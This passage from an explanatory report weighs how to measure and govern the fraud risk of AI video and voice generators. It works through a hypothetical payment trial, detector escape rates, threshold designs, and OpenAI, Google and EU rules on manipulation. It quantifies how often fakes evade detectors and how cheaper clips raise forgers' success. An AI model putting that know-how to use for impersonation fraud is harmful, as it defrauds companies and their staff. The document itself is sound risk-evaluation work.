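The last two rows seem to conflict about how serious the risk is. Almost every clip escapes detection, but the video persuades only four more people in every hundred than an email does.

To check whether the detectors are just bad, the developer runs them on clips from an older generator, and they catch 70% of those. They work on some fakes, so the new clips probably lack the traces they detect. But no one used a detector in the payment trial, so whether a detector could catch a clip couldn't have affected what the staff did.

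A third group of 800 in the trial saw a genuine video message from the executive, and only 18% of them started a payment. The fake therefore produced about two-thirds of the increase that the genuine message did, although this fraction is very uncertain because the differences are small. The fake had a modest effect mainly because the staff distrust payment requests that arrive by message, whoever appears in them. The same clip might do far more damage at a company where people do whatever the executive asks.

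Both results are correct, so platforms and banks shouldn't rely on current detectors, and companies shouldn't relax their payment procedures.

The developer should compare its 10-point limit with the top of the interval, 7 points, not the best estimate of 4. Even 7 is below the limit, so this trial gives no reason to cancel the release. But the trial covered only recorded messages to staff with payment procedures, not live calls or fake pleas for money from a child to a parent. A sensible decision would be to release the generator with a consent check for cloned faces and voices, give detector companies sample clips beforehand, and hold back live use until someone has tested it.

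### Why an index would mislead

Combining the results into one score can hide important differences in risk. The average of a 94% escape rate and a 4-point uplift is 49. A second generator with a 58% escape rate and a 40-point uplift would get the same score, even though it would be ten times as helpful for payment fraud.

The score also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. If the developer expressed the video's 4-point increase as two-thirds of the possible increase, the score would rise from 49 to 80 on the same evidence.

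*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes a Systemic Risk Index for AI models. The index reports the average, the worst case and the gap between them, so a bad result is visible even when the average is good. This works when the tests share a scale. To judge whether a 94% escape rate is worse than a 4-point uplift, someone would have to decide how many extra victims are as bad as one more undetected clip, which no experiment can settle.

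### Three thresholds

A developer can also commit itself in advance to act when a generator crosses a threshold.

The simplest threshold is that people can't tell the output from real media. Checking this requires a forced-choice test with matched real items, then an equivalence test with a margin chosen beforehand. The invented generator stays below the threshold because viewers were right 58% of the time, which is outside the margin of 45% to 55%. But a generator can harm people long before it reaches this threshold. The students in staged interviews, for example, obeyed a poor voice copy. The threshold is also less useful for media where generators are already close to it. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones in 2025, so a regulator would learn little from finding that another voice generator had reached this level.

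A threshold of "clearly better than existing means" needs a randomised trial with a comparison group. It is closer to what matters, but the baseline can drift if each new version is compared with the last. If each version raises compliance by 3 points, none crosses a 10-point limit, yet four together add 12 points. A fixed baseline prevents this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe risks, measures added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

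Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, because a release adds little danger if a similar model with few safeguards is already available. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, fraud could rise steadily without any one release appearing responsible. This threshold also doesn't account for how easily a generator can make more attempts.

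The third threshold, expected harm above a set level, takes cost and volume into account:

extra harm = (attempts with the generator × success rate × loss) − (attempts without it × success rate × loss)

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, a second employee stops 80% of the payments, and each successful fraud costs $20,000. With emails, 2.4% of attempts succeed after that check, and the losses are $4.8 million. With videos, 3.2% succeed and the losses are $6.4 million, so the generator adds $1.6 million. Given the interval from the trial, the added losses could be between about $0.2 million and $3 million. If cheap video also doubles the number of attempts, the added losses are $8 million.

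The guessed number of attempts therefore affects the result more than everything the trial measured, and nobody has good data on it. Wu and colleagues point out that incident reports can't show how common misuse is, and that price lists show what access costs rather than how much abuse takes place. The calculation is even less reliable for a rare disaster, such as a fake that starts a bank run, and there is no obvious way to put a price on a distorted election.

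The second threshold with a fixed baseline is the most practical for a release decision. The expected-harm calculation is still worth doing under several assumptions about volume, because it shows which unknowns could change the decision. A generator that passes an equivalence test should get more behavioural testing, whatever its earlier results were.

### How company and EU rules treat media deception

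Developers already have formal thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Whether deceptive media should have one too is in dispute.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion was the category closest to media deception. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, after its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

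OpenAI says many persuasion risks "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and don't fit its criteria. It doesn't discuss each criterion, but it refers to its definition of severe harm, which is probably the hardest for deepfake fraud to meet. The fake video meeting described earlier reportedly cost a company $26 million, and it would take more than 7,000 such frauds to reach $200 billion. Measurability is a weaker reason to exclude these risks, since randomised trials can measure whether a fake changes what people do.

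According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mainly address politics rather than fraud, such as using an executive's cloned voice or face to request a payment.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it complies with new rules in California and the EU. This one does list harmful manipulation as a risk, including influence operations and election interference. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than in the other framework. But OpenAI describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach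 "exploratory" and writes that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

Google has set a level for harmful manipulation, which it also calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations in a way likely to cause severe harm. The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model". That could cover an AI that phones people in a cloned voice and argues with them. It doesn't seem to cover a fake video made with the model and posted online, because the viewers never interact with the model.

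Google DeepMind (2026) tested manipulation in a human study designed much like the uplift trials described earlier. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI groups, one with explicit steering and one without. They measured participants' attitudes before and after, and their behaviour. Adding a group that receives generated video could extend the method to media deception.

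The EU's rules go further on paper. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The definition covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". A fake video sent to a finance minister or to millions of voters could count, but one sent to a single accounts clerk probably wouldn't.

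Signatories to the code must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and test the model in the relevant media. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The code allows other criteria for some risks, but not for the four it names. OpenAI's public framework has no levels for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. But the public document is only a summary, so the version OpenAI gives to regulators may contain more.

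The code's wording was a compromise. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as violations of fundamental rights. The four named risks mostly reflect the focus on extreme dangers. False content and intimate images made without consent appear only among the examples that signatories must consider when they look for further risks. The code also applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, so a company that makes only a video generator may fall outside it.

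### The case for a formal threshold, and against it

With a threshold, developers would have to measure the danger before release and decide in advance how to respond. A formal category would make it hard for OpenAI to keep warning of more convincing deepfakes without measuring them.

The harm is also less speculative than some dangers companies already track. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deception and fraud using AI-generated content among harms that are already happening. Monitoring after release, which OpenAI prefers, also has serious limits. A developer can see what its users request, but it usually can't see who received the output or what they did next. If it has published the model's parameters, it can't see the requests either.

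The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the persuasion category one of the best parts of OpenAI's first framework and objected that the company had not kept it even as a subject for further research. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, was less critical, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter, or cover it in its usage rules. Krishna added that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

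The best argument against a threshold is that the danger depends heavily on what happens outside the model. A developer can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen without losing many customers, but film-makers and advertisers pay for realistic footage of a person talking. Wu and colleagues conclude that institutions should protect important decisions by consulting authenticated records and confirming facts through an independent channel.

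Product rules and the law can also target the deception itself. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* forbids using the video generator for misinformation or misrepresentation, and fraud is illegal whatever tools the criminal uses. To help people trace a file's origin, OpenAI now adds Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside C2PA labels, though it acknowledges there is "no single solution to provenance". But a criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can ignore product rules.

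On the current evidence, deceptive media doesn't belong in the same class as biological weapons, because the documented losses are thousands of times too small. That justifies a milder response, but it doesn't justify leaving the capability unmeasured. A developer could commit to running a behavioural trial before each major release and respond to a bad result by adding consent checks, limiting the release or delaying one feature. Google did something similar, without a formal threshold, when it held back speech editing in Gemini Omni for more testing.

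### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers can't judge a result without knowing how the testers got it. Every report on a generator's capacity to deceive should include at least:

- the full claim, including the audience, the channel, the decision and the comparison;
- the exact version of the generator, the test dates and the safeguards in place;
- the number of people and items, and whether operators picked the best outputs or testers drew them at random;
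- the results for real items and comparison groups, with intervals;
- any threshold set beforehand, and the date on which the testers set it;
- tests that failed or gave no result;
- who paid for the work and who could veto publication;
- the changes that would make the conclusion out of date.

The EU code asks for much of this, but mostly in confidential reports to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must explain how they ran and scored each relevant test, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs. The public gets a summary at most, and companies can remove commercially sensitive details from it, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards.

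Some details would help forgers more than readers, so testers should withhold the prompts and editing steps behind the most convincing fakes, detector scores for individual files, and the names of companies whose checks failed. Another laboratory or a regulator can examine the prompts, steps and scores in confidence. Testers should tell each company about its own weaknesses first.

The overall results should be public. Knowing that 16% of accounts staff started a payment is of little use to a criminal, but it can help a company decide whether to require a phone call before each transfer. Publishing a ranking of generators is riskier because it could steer criminals towards the best one. Testers can address this by warning the developer and publishing after a fixed delay. Under the EU code's rules for independent evaluators, a developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business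 days.

### When to test again

The code requires signatories to finish a new risk assessment before they release a deliberate change that undermines the previous assessment. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Google reassesses a model if its abilities have grown enough to cast doubt on the earlier conclusion. OpenAI's triggers for a new assessment include new features and the release of a model's parameters.

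For deceptive media, testers can choose which tests to repeat according to what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | All tests, with an older generator included as a reference |
| Longer clips | Human detection, identity match and the payment trial |
| Live use | Calls with interruptions, unscripted questions and people who know the person |
| New editing tools | Evidence tests in which operators can correct faults over several rounds |
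| Published parameters | All tests without safeguards, including after training on one person |
| Lower price | The best-of-batch test and the expected-harm calculation |
| A serious incident | The test closest to what happened |

The row on editing follows Wu and colleagues' recommendation that security tests cover a whole series of edits instead of single prompts.

A price change is the easiest to overlook, because the model stays the same. OpenAI and Google don't mention price among their triggers. After Gemini Omni Flash's 30% price cut, the money that once bought 20 clips now buys 28. In the earlier example, where one clip in ten is convincing, that raises the chance of getting at least one convincing clip from 88% to 95%. A larger price cut could also make it profitable to target people who weren't worth the cost before, so testers should repeat the expected-harm calculation with more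 attempts.
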